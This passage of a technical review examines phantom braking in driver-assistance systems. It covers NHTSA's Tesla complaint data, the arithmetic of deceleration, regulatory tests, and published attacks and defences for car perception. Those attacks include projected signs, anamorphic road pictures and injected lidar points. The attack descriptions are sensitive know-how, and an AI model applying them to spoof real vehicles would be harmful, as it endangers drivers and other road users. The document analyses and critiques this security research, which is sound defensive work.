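NHTSA received 215 complaints about unexpected braking in the first 47 days of 2022, or more than four a day. In 2024 it received about one every eight days. This decline is steeper than it appears in Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The article compares recent yearly figures with the roughly 300 reports received by the time the probe opened, but rates are a fairer comparison because the 300 was a running total.

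The number of complaints at the opening of the investigation is uncertain. NHTSA gave it as 354 in 2022 and as 314 in the closing document, without explaining the change. NHTSA evidently removed some complaints, because its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) omits more than ten of the reference numbers published at the opening. The removed complaints may have been duplicates or about something else.

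Tesla released two updates in February and March 2022 to reduce unexpected slowing, but complaints continued. NHTSA (2022) had 758 when it wrote to Tesla on 4 May, having received an average of five or six a day since the investigation opened. These complaints do not show that the updates failed, because drivers may have been reporting older events. NHTSA notes that complaints tended to arrive around public events, including the October recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage.

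The decline in complaints should also be interpreted cautiously, because as news coverage faded, some owners may have stopped reporting the slowdowns, grown used to them or switched the features off. Still, such a large and lasting drop probably reflects a real improvement in the software, even if the complaints cannot measure it.

### How hard the cars braked

Dividing the loss of speed by the time it took gives the average deceleration. NHTSA's ranges allow anything from 1.5 to 8.9 m/s²:

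| Loss of speed | Time | Average deceleration | Share of gravity | Gap lost by a follower who reacts in 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 3 s | 1.5 m/s² | 15% | 6.7 m |
| 10 mph | 1 s | 4.5 m/s² | 46% | 6.7 m |
| 20 mph | 3 s | 3.0 m/s² | 30% | 13.4 m |
| 20 mph | 1 s | 8.9 m/s² | 91% | 13.4 m |

The mildest of these slowdowns would feel like ordinary braking, and the hardest is close to an emergency stop on a dry road. NHTSA does not report that any particular car lost 20 mph in one second, so the last row is an outer limit rather than a typical event. FenderBender's *NHTSA Requests Tesla Response by June 20 on 'Phantom Braking'* quotes one owner's complaint of a drop from 80 to 69 mph in less than a second. The deceleration in that case would be more than 4.9 m/s², or half of gravity.

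The last column assumes that the car behind starts at the same speed and that its driver copies the braking exactly after a delay:

gap lost = loss of speed × reaction time

Harder braking does not increase this distance as long as the following car can brake equally hard. At 70 mph, a driver two seconds behind has a gap of 63 metres and would still have about 49 metres left after the worst slowdown in the table. A driver half a second behind has less than 16 metres, which is just enough if the two cars brake equally hard. If the second car brakes half as hard, it needs about 18 metres and hits the first.

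The calculation supports NHTSA's view that the typical slowdown posed little danger in well-spaced traffic. It also suggests that a complete stop from a lower speed can be worse. If a car stops from 35 mph, as Weedman's did, the same follower loses about 23 metres of following distance, but a driver one second behind at that speed has only 16 metres.

Drivers estimated most of these speeds and times. In July 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for measurements of the peak and average deceleration, duration and speeds in 148 video clips that an earlier investigation had classified as false-positive slowdowns (*Information Request ID PE22-002-02*, 2024). The clips indicate that the car slowed down in error in these cases, and not for a good reason that the driver had overlooked.

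The closing document contains none of the measurements. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its answer secret permanently, arguing that competitors could learn from them and others could use them to smear the brand. Commercial secrecy is a legitimate concern for software details, but a weaker argument for withholding averages of how hard the cars braked. Outsiders could use those averages to check the agency's judgment about the danger.

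### What complaint counts leave out

A driver can report that the road was clear, but not what the software detected. In a 2024 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to identify the target detected in each event. That information would be the most direct evidence of a cause, but the closing document does not include the answers.

The sunshine and shadows in the complaints suggest a possible cause. A camera could mistake a flat, dark, sharp-edged shadow on the asphalt for an object, much as it can mistake a projected picture for one. But people do much of their driving in daylight, and NHTSA does not compare the complaints with the amount of driving in sunny and cloudy weather, so sunshine could be common in the complaints simply because it is common on the road.

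The complaints also miss many events. Tesla had 25,731 reports, about 22 for every complaint to NHTSA, and the combined total without duplicates was 25,900. Even this total excludes drivers who pressed the accelerator and did not report it. NHTSA also lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers but does not explain in the document whether they cover all the reports. If they do, each affected car accounts for about seven reports on average, and a small share of owners produced the whole record.

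These reports cannot yield a reliable rate. If the 695,000 cars had each covered 40,000 miles, there would be roughly one report per million miles. But one report may describe a dozen slowdowns, and drivers cover many miles without the features engaged, so the rate of slowdowns per mile of assisted driving could be many times higher.

The absence of crashes is more informative, but by the statistical rule used earlier for the 5,000 road signs, no crashes in 25,900 reports is still compatible with a true rate of up to one crash in about 8,600 reports. This assumes that a crash is as likely to be recorded as an ordinary complaint, but a driver hit from behind after a sudden slowdown might report the collision to an insurer without mentioning Autopilot.

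### Did the removal of radar cause the slowdowns?

Tesla began building some cars without radar in May 2021, according to Not Tesla App's *NHTSA is asking Tesla for more information after 'phantom braking' complaints*. These cars' driver-assistance features relied on cameras alone. NHTSA found that some patterns in Tesla's complaint and field data matched the timing of the change. Electrek reported that owners of older Model 3 and Model Y cars also noticed more phantom braking, especially after the software update that introduced camera-only Autopilot. If so, the problem depended on how the software used the cars' sensors, and not only on differences in the newly built cars.

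Removing radar could plausibly increase false braking, because radar measures closing speed directly, while camera-based software has to infer it from changes in the picture. A bad estimate could make the software detect a danger that isn't there, as happened with the fault that led to the October recall. But radar also produces false detections, so removing it could also, in principle, reduce false braking.

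The timing fits other explanations too. NHTSA dates the rise in complaints from November 2021, about six months after the first cars without radar but only days after the recall. Tesla changed the software along with the sensors, so their effects are hard to separate. Complaints later fell almost to nothing, although Tesla had not returned to relying on radar. If removing radar did cause the slowdowns, better software seems to have largely made up for it.

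*EyeDAS* (Levy, Nassi and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier cases, the Sydney bus and Weedman's billboard, in which Teslas reacted to flat pictures despite having radar and ultrasonic sensors. Both happened before May 2021. The evidence for them comes from press reports, and radar cannot read a sign, but they show that removing radar cannot explain every false detection in a Tesla.

A better test would compare 2021 cars built shortly before the change with those built shortly after, per mile driven with the assistance features on. NHTSA asked Tesla for build dates, mileages and software versions, so it may have had much of the data needed for this, but it did not publish such a comparison.

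Radar-equipped cars from other manufacturers could provide another check. The comparison group in NHTSA's 2024 letter included only newer Teslas, from the 2023 and 2024 model years, so it could help assess Tesla's updates but not how Tesla differs from other makers. A comparison across makers would also have to separate false emergency braking from slowdowns under cruise control, because another company's emergency-braking complaints may resemble the problem in the October recall more than the slowdowns in the closed investigation.

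### Attacks on public roads

None of these records contains a confirmed phantom attack. The moon, the restaurant sign, the billboard and the bus were not meant to deceive a car. Tesla traced the recall to its own software, and NHTSA attributed no slowdown to an attacker in its closing document. Nassi and colleagues staged the stop sign hidden in a digital advertisement as a demonstration on a closed road. In a smaller experiment, a Jalopnik writer fooled a Mazda's sign reader with marker pens and a misspelled sign.

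The pattern of the complaints also makes attacks an unlikely explanation for most of them. Many of the slowdowns happened in bright sunshine, when projected images fade. An attacker would also have to place phantoms in many different locations, each where a car at highway speed could detect them. A software fault much more easily explains why so many owners of the same models had similar experiences, and why the complaints became rare after updates.

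These arguments do not rule out a few attacks among thousands of accidental events. A sign that appears for half a second leaves nothing at the roadside to photograph, and a driver who missed it would report the same sudden slowdown on an empty road as the others. To confirm an attack, an investigator would need the car's camera recording, its list of detected objects, and physical evidence such as a projector or the billboard's playback log.

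## Simulations and track tests of the whole vehicle

In a simulation or on a test track, researchers choose the false object and can record the car's response, unlike investigators of a slowdown on a public road. Few published tests follow an error from the sensor to the brakes, so much of what is known about the stages in between comes from analysis.

### How a false object reaches the brakes

In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues draw each attack as a graph. Its points are errors in one part of the system, such as a false vehicle among the lidar detections. Each link from one error to the next has a condition, and if the condition is not met, the error goes no further. The researchers rate errors roughly, mostly as low, medium or high, on four main properties:

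- Precision is how closely the attacker controls the error.
- Continuity is how steadily the error lasts, from a single frame to every frame.
- Intensity is how far the error exceeds ordinary sensor faults.
- Distance is how close to the car the error takes effect.

One of their examples is a false vehicle that a laser creates in lidar data. A car that fuses lidar and camera detections accepts the false vehicle only if it gives more weight to the lidar than to the camera, which records an empty road. The false vehicle must also appear close to the moving car to cause hard braking directly. Zhang and colleagues consider objects less than 5 metres away hard to fake against modern sensors and robust detectors.

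A false vehicle farther away can still cause hard braking if the software forecasts that it will cut in. If it shifts half a metre towards the car's lane in half a second, the tracker calculates a sideways speed of one metre a second, and a three-second forecast moves it three metres, almost the width of a lane. To cause braking this way, the error must be much more consistent from frame to frame. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a false forecast was substantially harder to sustain over six frames than to produce in one.

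Tracking can make an intermittent detection error more persistent. Suppose a tracker running at 20 frames a second accepts an object after three detections in a row, and an attack fools the detector in half of all frames. If the frames are independent, the attack has a 12.5% chance of succeeding in any given three consecutive frames, but a 79% chance of producing at least one such run within a second. If the attack works in one frame in ten, the chance of such a run within a second is below 2%. The success rate per frame, which many attack papers report, can therefore greatly understate or overstate the effect on the car.

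A false object ahead gives the planner a reason to brake, but a false road sign affects the car's plan only indirectly, and only if the car obeys signs and has no map that contradicts them. Zhang and colleagues find that such indirect errors cause braking or collisions only in carefully designed situations. The Tesla billboard test met these conditions, but the Mobileye tests could not, because the device does not control the brakes.

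The survey finds other gaps in earlier studies besides the lack of tests with sensor fusion. Many studies did not check whether the false object was close enough to affect the car, and many assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the software. Some lidar attacks used point patterns optimised in simulation, and it is unclear whether a real laser could reproduce them reliably.

Fifteen vehicle security researchers checked the graphs, each reviewing a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every measure of accuracy, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. The graphs contain no probabilities, so they are better at showing why an attack should fail than at predicting how often it would succeed.

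Zhang and colleagues also showed that software can misjudge a real vehicle even when no false object is present. When they delayed the lidar stream in recorded driving data by one second, a detector that combines lidar and camera data missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. In another example, they shifted the car's estimated position by less than a metre, and the software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. Each result is a single example, and neither involved driving a car.

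### A picture that looks solid from one viewpoint

An anamorphic picture is a distorted image that looks right from only one viewpoint. Street artists use the technique to paint holes and staircases on flat pavements. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) proposes placing such pictures of cars on the road so that an approaching car's camera would detect a vehicle ahead. Unlike a projection, a printed picture doesn't fade in daylight. Nassi's team had already used the same principle when it reshaped its projected pedestrian to look right from the approaching Tesla.

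The geometry limits what such a picture can show. If the camera is at height *H* and the near edge of the picture is at distance *d*, an object that should appear to have height *h* needs a picture of this length:

length on the road = *d* × *h* / (*H* − *h*)

For a camera 1.4 metres above the road, a flat picture must be 20 metres long to imitate an object one metre tall seen from 8 metres away. Its far edge must also be 3.5 times as wide as its near edge, so if the near edge is as wide as a car, the far edge is wider than most lanes. The required length grows without limit as the object's height approaches the camera's, so a flat picture cannot imitate anything taller than the camera. Many cars are taller than 1.4 metres, so the false car would have to be unusually low. A detector may still accept it, as the Mobileye device accepted signs that were far too small.

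Shuvo and Hossain tested the pictures only in CARLA, the driving simulator that Yahia's team used for its mirror attacks. They designed the pictures using one research detector and tried them on four others, at speeds from 20 to 50 mph and in different weather and light. They took 25 measurements for each metre of the approach. They counted an attack as successful in a frame if the detector detected the false object with a score above 80%.

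The detectors began to detect the false car at about 10 metres. In the speed tests, the success rate reached 100% before the distance fell to 7 metres. The abstract's figure of "over 90%" applies to the best conditions. Averaged over distances from 3 to 9 metres, the success rate was 71% in sunny and cloudy weather, 63% at night, 62% in the evening and 56% in rain.

The averages for the four detectors ranged from 27% to 71%. The researchers attribute the lowest figure to that detector's weaker accuracy rather than to resistance to the attack. Their success threshold probably contributed, because the test counted nothing below 80% and the detector's accuracy was normally only 65% to 75%.

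A car can drive over a picture unharmed, so the danger is that it brakes and the car behind hits it. A late detection leaves little time for braking. Suppose a car at 30 mph detects the picture at 8 metres, waits three frames and then brakes at 9 m/s². It loses about 11 mph before it reaches the picture. At 50 mph, with detection at 7 metres, it loses only 3 or 4 mph. The car would lose more speed if the software remembered the object and kept braking, but Shuvo and Hossain report detections and do not measure braking. They argue that the short detection distance makes the attack more dangerous because the car has no time for a safe manoeuvre, but that would be true only of a real obstacle.

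The paper's timing is also inconsistent. It gives a reaction window of 0.18 seconds at 50 mph, in which a car travels 4 metres, but the attack supposedly worked at every speed before the car was 7 metres away.

The claim that people would take the pictures for ordinary road markings is also doubtful, and the researchers report no test with viewers. A driver's eyes are close to the camera behind the windscreen, so the driver would see nearly the same illusion. Pedestrians would be more likely to overlook it, because the distortion makes the car hard to recognise from the pavement.

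### False warnings between connected cars

Connected cars exchange short radio messages about their position, speed and braking. Shuvo and Hossain used a traffic and radio simulation to study what happens when a car mistakes a picture for an obstacle and warns the cars around it. The affected cars send emergency messages ten times a second instead of once a second, and a roadside station passes these on to every vehicle within 300 metres. The other cars brake or change their routes, and the radio channel becomes congested.

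The researchers measured the peak age of information, which is how old the latest update becomes before the next one arrives. It rose from 170 milliseconds to 287 with 60 vehicles and to 321 with 120. At 30 mph, a car travels about two metres in the extra 151 milliseconds. That could matter to cars following each other closely, but it does not justify the paper's claim that one picture can reduce a whole network's awareness "to unsafe levels".

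The baseline of 170 milliseconds is also hard to interpret. If each car normally sends one message a second, the latest information about it should be about a second old just before the next message arrives. The researchers may have combined messages from many cars.

The simulation shows a real weakness in exchanging warnings between cars. Digital signatures can prove that a message came from a genuine car, but they don't prevent this false warning, because a genuine car sends it to report what its software detected. A receiving car would need its own evidence, or reports from other cars with a different view, to reject the warning.

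### A projector and a robot car

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* reports a physical test with a projector, but on a small robot moving at 1 to 2 metres a second. A model calculated a target point on the track from the lower half of each camera frame, and simple control software turned the wheels towards it. The robot used no other sensor to check the camera.

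In each run, the robot drove normally for 5 seconds, and then a projector cast false lane lines onto the track for 8 seconds. The researchers compared this with attacks that altered the camera images, changed the steering commands or delayed the software, and ran each attack ten times. They measured how far the steering command moved from its normal average, on the control software's own scale.

| Condition | Average steering deviation | Change in processing time |
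|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.018 | – |
| Delayed frames | 0.067 | +1,317% |
| Projected lane lines | 0.274 | −6.5% |
| Camera images altered in a single step | 0.272 | +23.8% |
| Camera images altered in repeated steps | 0.419 | +3,360% |
| Steering commands replaced | 0.723 | +2.1% |

The projected lines changed the steering about as much as the simpler digital attack did, but required no access to the robot's software. They also barely changed the computer's workload, so a monitor that checks for unusual processing would miss them.

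The reported confidence interval for the projector, 0.226 to 0.322, is about half as wide as it should be for ten runs with that much variation. A wider interval would still lie far above the baseline, so this does not affect the main result. The researchers also did not measure the robot's path, which is a larger limitation because the steering figures do not show how far the robot went off the track.

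The robot lacked almost all the stages where Zhang and colleagues expect errors to disappear. It had no tracking, sensor fusion or separate planner, so its model's output went nearly straight to the wheels. The test therefore confirms that projected lane lines can steer a machine that relies entirely on its camera, as they steered the Model X in 2020, but it gives no evidence about braking for false objects.

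| Work | What was simulated or recorded | What was physical | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Recorded driving data with errors added | No vehicle | Detections, tracks and forecasts |
| Shuvo and Hossain | Road, picture, camera, traffic and radio | Nothing | Detections and age of messages |
| *Experimental Evaluation* | Nothing in the projector test; software produced the other attacks | Robot, track and projector | Steering commands |

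### The US tests for false braking

Regulators test complete cars on closed tracks, but not against attackers. The US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 sets minimum requirements for automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. Most of its tests check whether the car brakes when it should, including 12 combinations of pedestrian movement and lighting. Only two situations test for false braking, according to the regulation's text in the eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

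One test uses a steel plate like those that cover holes during roadworks. The plate is 3.7 metres long, 2.4 metres wide and 25 millimetres thick, and lies flat in the car's path. A car can safely drive over it, but the plate can return a strong radar echo. In the other test, two dummy vehicles stand side by side, 4.5 metres apart, and the car drives between them. Software that miscalculates their position or the car's own path could predict a collision.

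In both tests, the car approaches at 80 km/h, and the tester holds that speed from five seconds, or 111 metres, before the plate or gap. In some runs the tester does not brake. In others, the tester presses the brake pedal 1.1 seconds before reaching it, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 times gravity. The car fails if its system adds a peak deceleration of at least 0.25 times gravity to any deceleration from the tester's braking.

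This criterion limits how hard the car brakes but not how long it brakes. Two seconds of braking just below the limit would take almost 18 km/h off the car's speed. The Model X that slowed from 18 to 14 mph for a projected pedestrian might also have stayed within the limit. It would have if it braked evenly over more than about three-quarters of a second.

Neither test includes a projected or displayed object. The test conditions also exclude many of the situations in which drivers and researchers have found false detections. Both tests take place in daylight of at least 2,000 lux, with no overhead structures and no other objects within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path, which rules out most roadside billboards. The tester may not drive towards a low sun. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for the trucking industry, reports that truck drivers have complained of false braking for overpass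 shadows and for guardrails on bends. The tests for light vehicles include neither.

Adding a projection to the daylight tests would achieve little. A projector that adds 400 lux to a surface lit at 2,000 lux makes the bright parts of its picture only 20% brighter than the dark parts. A projection would be more useful in the pedestrian tests, some of which take place at 0.2 lux or less. The regulator would then have to decide whether a car may slow a little for a projected person or must ignore the projection.

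The night tests could make cars more vulnerable to projections. A manufacturer might pass them by making its camera software accept fainter figures, and that software would probably accept projected figures more readily too. The standard also generally forbids an off switch for emergency braking, so owners troubled by false braking could not disable it.

NHTSA considered two alternatives to its track tests for false braking, according to the contents list of the final rule. One was documents showing that the manufacturer had followed a recognised development process. The other was a requirement to store data, which could have helped investigators find out what a car had detected before it braked. The standard kept the two track tests.

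### When the US standard takes effect

The standard became a final rule in May 2024, but manufacturers do not yet have to comply. In November 2024, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) granted parts of several petitions for changes, mainly to clarify the warning signals and correct one pedestrian test. In January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked a federal court to review the rule. The court suspended the case the next month while the government reconsidered the standard, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

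The current deadline is 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both dates back by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication to comment, so the change is not final, although the announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking, so the final standard may treat the subject differently.

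The carmakers argue that the rule would cause erratic braking. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, says the Alliance considers it unrealistic to require cars to avoid collisions at up to 62 mph. At the higher speeds, the tester also brakes, but the car must be able to stop on its own from up to 80 km/h.

The carmakers' argument has some merit. To avoid a collision at 80 km/h, a car that brakes at 9 m/s² must start braking at least 1.2 seconds before it would hit the object, compared with 0.6 seconds at 40 km/h. The software must therefore act when the object is farther away and the driver may still be about to steer around it. But the carmakers also have a commercial interest in a weaker rule, and NHTSA estimates that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. Evidence of how often cars brake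 falsely when tuned to meet the standard would help settle the dispute.

### The UN rule on false reactions

Many countries outside the United States apply UN Regulation 152, which covers automatic emergency braking in cars and vans. The European Union has required automatic emergency braking that responds to vehicles ahead in all new cars since July 2024. Regulation 152 requires manufacturers to design the system to minimise false warnings and to avoid emergency braking when there is no risk of an imminent collision.

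Manufacturers demonstrate this mainly in a safety assessment, in which an independent technical service examines how they designed and tested the system. The current version of the regulation lists traffic situations for the assessment, such as turning at a junction where another vehicle has stopped. It sets no limit on false braking comparable to the US figure of 0.25 times gravity.

An assessment can cover more situations than two track tests can, but outsiders cannot easily check it because manufacturers do not normally publish their evidence. The listed situations involve real vehicles and roadside objects, and none requires a projected or displayed image. An assessor could ask about phantoms, but a car can obtain approval without being tested against one on a track.

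### Accidental and deliberate phantoms in the standards

Separate standards cover accidents and attacks. ISO 21448, an international standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken. Manufacturers that follow it must look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, including conditions they don't yet know about, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not cover cyberattacks.

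ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks on a vehicle's electronic systems. Manufacturers list possible attacks, estimate the harm and difficulty of each, and decide which risks to reduce. UN Regulation 155 makes this work a legal requirement in countries that apply it. A manufacturer must have an approved system for managing cybersecurity before it can get approval for a new type of car, and must continue to monitor attacks after the cars are sold. The ISO standards are voluntary in themselves, and the United States does not apply the UN regulation.

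The same false detection can therefore fall under different standards depending on its cause:

| Event | Most relevant standard |
|---|---|
| Software mistakes the moon for a yellow light | ISO 21448 |
| Car stops for a stop sign printed in an ordinary advertisement | ISO 21448 |
| Attacker inserts a stop sign into a digital billboard | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 |
| Chips fail to communicate and the car misjudges another vehicle's speed | ISO 26262, on faults in a car's electronics |

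Separating safety from security makes sense for estimating risk. A manufacturer can estimate how often cars pass misleading advertisements, but past frequency is a poor guide to future attacks because an attacker chooses the time and place. The division is less useful for finding a remedy, because both stop signs fool the detector through the same weakness. If separate teams handle safety and security, each may leave the problem to the other.

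Projected phantoms are especially hard to fit into cybersecurity work, because the attacker does not break into the car or alter its software. Mobileye's executives did not regard the 2019 demonstration as spoofing. If a manufacturer's cybersecurity team took the same view, it could leave projections out of its analysis, and the safety team could also exclude them because they are deliberate attacks.

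## Software that checks whether a detected object is real

Without changing the car's sensors, a manufacturer can add software that checks each detection before the planner acts on it. This check can accept a phantom or reject a real object, and most published tests measure the first error much better than the second.

### How GhostBusters examines a sign

Nassi and colleagues designed GhostBusters in response to the phantoms that had fooled the Tesla and the Mobileye device. It uses only camera images, so it would also work in a car without radar or lidar. The team compared hundreds of phantoms with real objects and identified seven features that might tell them apart: size, viewing angle, focus, context, surface, lighting and depth. GhostBusters uses the last four.

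After the car's object detector finds a sign, GhostBusters cuts the sign and its surroundings out of the frame. It then passes a different version of the cut-out to each of four small neural networks:

| Network | Input | What can reveal a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The surroundings, with the sign blanked out | A place where no sign would stand, such as the sky |
| Surface | The sign in full colour | Bricks or leaves showing through the picture |
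| Light | The highest of the three colour values at each pixel | A sign that is brighter than a real one |
| Depth | The movement of each part of the picture between frames | A sign that moves exactly like the wall behind it |

The depth network relies on this movement, known as optical flow, because nearby objects move outwards across the picture faster than distant ones as a car drives forward. For a stationary object at distance *d*, seen by a forward-facing camera on a car travelling at speed *v*:

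speed across the picture = *p* × *v* / *d*

Here *p* is the object's distance from the centre of the picture. A real sign 20 metres away therefore moves across the picture twice as fast as the patch of wall that appears next to it but is 40 metres away. A sign projected onto the wall moves at the same speed as the wall around it.

A fifth network makes the final decision. It receives the internal outputs of the other four, which are lists of numbers with more detail than a final score, instead of their yes-or-no answers. The researchers chose this design because a single network could learn to rely on brightness alone and fail on a dim phantom. In 90% of the test samples, at least one of the four networks disagreed with the others, so they had evidently learned different things.

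GhostBusters has about one million adjustable values, compared with 138 million in VGG19, a widely used image-recognition network. On a desktop graphics card, it took 1.2 milliseconds per sign, a small part of the 50 milliseconds between frames at 20 frames a second. The test used batches of 500 signs, so a sign processed alone may take longer.

### How well it separated phantoms from real signs

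The researchers collected pictures of real signs by driving around city streets at night with a dashboard camera, and pictures of phantoms by driving past signs projected onto nine different surfaces. They used 20,432 of these images for training and another 5,108 for testing. The context network also had to learn where signs do not belong, so the team trained it on 20,658 more road pictures with the centre blanked out. In some of these, the blanked-out area had contained a sign.

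GhostBusters detected 99.4% of the phantoms when its threshold was set so that it rejected no real signs. A single network trained on the same task detected 97.6%, so using several networks cut the share of missed phantoms from 2.4% to 0.6%.

Without GhostBusters, phantoms fooled seven research sign detectors in 81.2% to 99.7% of cases. The researchers report that GhostBusters cut this rate to 0.01% in one account and to less than 1% on average in another. A detection rate of 99.4% would leave 0.6% of phantoms undetected, which agrees with the second figure. The 0.01% figure may come from a stricter threshold that also rejects some real signs, or it may be a fraction (0.01, or 1%) misprinted as a percentage, so "less than 1%" is safer to use.

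Even this figure applies only to projected signs at night. Projections fade in daylight, but the software must still accept real signs then, and GhostBusters had no daytime examples of signs in glare or partial shadow. It could also mistake electronic speed-limit signs for projections, because they emit light, as projections appear to. The context network may classify a real stop sign as out of place when it is on the side of a school bus or in a road worker's hand. The researchers report no tests of these cases.

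The test set also lacked the two phantoms that had made a Model X brake. One depicted a pedestrian, and the other appeared on a television, whose smooth screen would give the surface network little to detect.

Some test images may have been too similar to the training images, since a dashboard camera records many nearly identical pictures of the same sign. If the researchers divided the images at random, pictures from one drive past a sign would have ended up in both sets. Keeping every image of one surface out of training and using those images for testing would be a harder and more informative test.

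### What zero false rejections shows

If half of the 5,108 test images showed real signs, GhostBusters correctly accepted all 2,554 of them. By the statistical rule used earlier for 5,000 road signs, its true rate of false rejections could still be as high as:

3 / 2,554 ≈ 0.12%

That is roughly one real sign in a thousand. At this rate, a car that passes 200 signs a day would wrongly reject one about every four days.

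The rule holds only if the images are independent. If each real sign appeared in ten images, the test covered only about 255 signs, and the limit rises to 1.2%. The same car could then reject two real signs a day.

The researchers also tuned the threshold to give zero false rejections. If they did this on the test images, the tuning guaranteed that result. The limit of 0.12% would still apply, but the best estimate for a new sign would be about 1 in 2,555. A new sign is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 2,554 scores already recorded, so that is its chance of scoring worse than all of them and falling on the wrong side of the threshold.

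The effect of a false rejection depends on the rest of the software. If the car checks a sign in every frame and stores it after one acceptance, a single false rejection delays storing a real sign by only a twentieth of a second. But a phantom would also need only one acceptance to be stored. If GhostBusters misses 0.6% of phantom images, and its errors in different frames are independent, a phantom that stays in view for two seconds (40 frames) has a 21% chance of being accepted at least once. The errors are probably not independent, so the true chance may be lower.

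### Attackers who know about GhostBusters

The team tested GhostBusters with eight published attack methods that use full knowledge of a network to calculate misleading changes to a picture. Under these attacks, the combined system was more accurate than any of its four networks alone, by more than 50% on average. This supports using several networks, but the combined system may still accept many phantoms, because even a large improvement over a network that fails almost every time can leave many errors.

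An attacker on a real road has less freedom than these methods assume, because a projector controls the picture but not the texture of the wall or the car's headlights. The researchers also argue that solving one problem creates another. For example, a smooth wall makes a projected sign look more realistic but is seldom a plausible place for a sign. This argument is convincing for walls and trees but weaker for a small display on a roadside post, which would have a plausible position, a smooth surface and the right depth, so only the light network would have much to detect.

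The researchers do not report driving past a phantom designed to fool GhostBusters. As of 2026, no one appears to have published a test of the software in a production car.

### Telling flat objects from solid ones

GhostBusters checks signs, whereas EyeDAS, by Levy, Nassi and colleagues, checks people, animals and vehicles. It measures how much an object's blur, sharpness, colours and edges change between pictures taken 200 milliseconds apart. Pictures of a person in the street differ because the person moves against the background and the camera may refocus from one to the other, while a person on a poster stays fixed to the poster. A small model trained on 220 examples combines the four measurements.

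The researchers took 2,000 objects from dashboard videos recorded in seven cities. About 95% were solid, and the rest were pictures on billboards. Seven research detectors, used alone, accepted 71% to 100% of the pictures as real objects. Adding EyeDAS reduced that share to 2.4% without rejecting any solid objects.

All the published rates fit a test set of 42 flat objects, so the 2.4% probably represents a single error. With so few objects, the true error rate could be as high as 11%. The test set would also have contained about 1,740 solid objects. The software accepted all of them, but its true rate of wrongly rejecting solid objects could still be as high as one in 580. Such an error is more worrying when the object is a person or vehicle than when it is a road sign.

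The zero result also depended on choosing a threshold that every solid object in the test passed. At the standard threshold, EyeDAS accepted no flat objects but rejected 3.2% of the solid ones.

The results with fewer measurements show that the perfect setting is fragile. When EyeDAS used only blur and sharpness and had to accept every solid object, 59.5% of the flat objects also passed. Adding the edge measurement raised this to 100%, even though extra information should improve the results. One solid object with an unusually low score can cause this jump, because the threshold has to drop below that score. Other streets will contain other unusual objects, so a threshold that was perfect in the test may not be perfect elsewhere. When the researchers trained EyeDAS only on people and tested it on vehicles and animals, a quarter of the flat objects passed at the setting that accepted every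 solid one.

EyeDAS would not be able to tell a real road sign from a picture of one, because both are flat. This is an inference from how EyeDAS works, as Levy and colleagues did not test signs. GhostBusters avoids the problem by relying on its other three networks when depth is uninformative. A car could use EyeDAS only for objects that should be three-dimensional, which might stop it from braking for a projected pedestrian but would not help with a stop sign in an advertisement.

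Levy and colleagues acknowledge that EyeDAS may perform poorly in low light, when projected phantoms work best. It may also fail when neither the object nor its background moves. They consider this harmless if the car is also stationary, but a car waiting at a crossing could pull away if its software misclassified the pedestrian in front as a picture.

The EyeDAS paper reports no test against an attacker who knows about the system. Such an attacker could try to fool it with a video on a digital billboard, since the video's focus, colours and background can change from one frame to the next.

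### Why a few lidar points can pass for a car

Cao's team had made Baidu's Apollo software detect a nearby vehicle from only 60 points, although a real car 5 to 8 metres ahead returns about 2,000 to a 64-laser lidar. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) investigated why so few points were enough.

A real car returns few lidar points when another object hides most of it or when it is far away. Detectors have to recognise such cars, so they learn that a small group of points can be a vehicle. But the detectors had not learned that a car that is close and in full view cannot return so few points.

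The researchers tested the idea on KITTI, a public collection of driving data recorded in Karlsruhe, Germany. They moved the points of 100 partly hidden vehicles to a spot 5 to 8 metres in front of the car, with nothing in between. Three detectors of different designs still detected every vehicle, usually with almost the same confidence. The result was the same for 100 vehicles that had been more than 30 metres away. One group of only 38 points fooled all three detectors.

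This flaw allows an attack that requires no knowledge of the detector. The attacker copies the points of a hidden or distant car and injects them close to the victim. With more than 60 points, the attack succeeded in over 80% of tests on all three detectors. By contrast, 20 patterns the team optimised for Apollo with Cao's earlier method all failed on the other two detectors.

In most of these tests, the researchers digitally inserted points into recorded scans, within the limits of a laser that could reliably inject 200 points across 10 degrees. They produced only two patterns physically, by firing the laser at a lidar in their laboratory, not at a moving car. They then added the recorded points to the road data, and these patterns succeeded in 75% to 98% of scans, depending on the detector.

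With more training on the usual data, the detectors became more accurate, but the attack also succeeded more often. Nassi and colleagues suggest retraining on examples missing from the training data as one remedy for camera phantoms, but Sun and colleagues found that this worked badly for lidar. When they added false vehicles to the training data, the attack's success rate fell only from 84% to 70% on one detector and from 88% to 80% on another. Both detectors also became more than 10% worse at detecting the most difficult real cars.

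### Two defences based on occlusion

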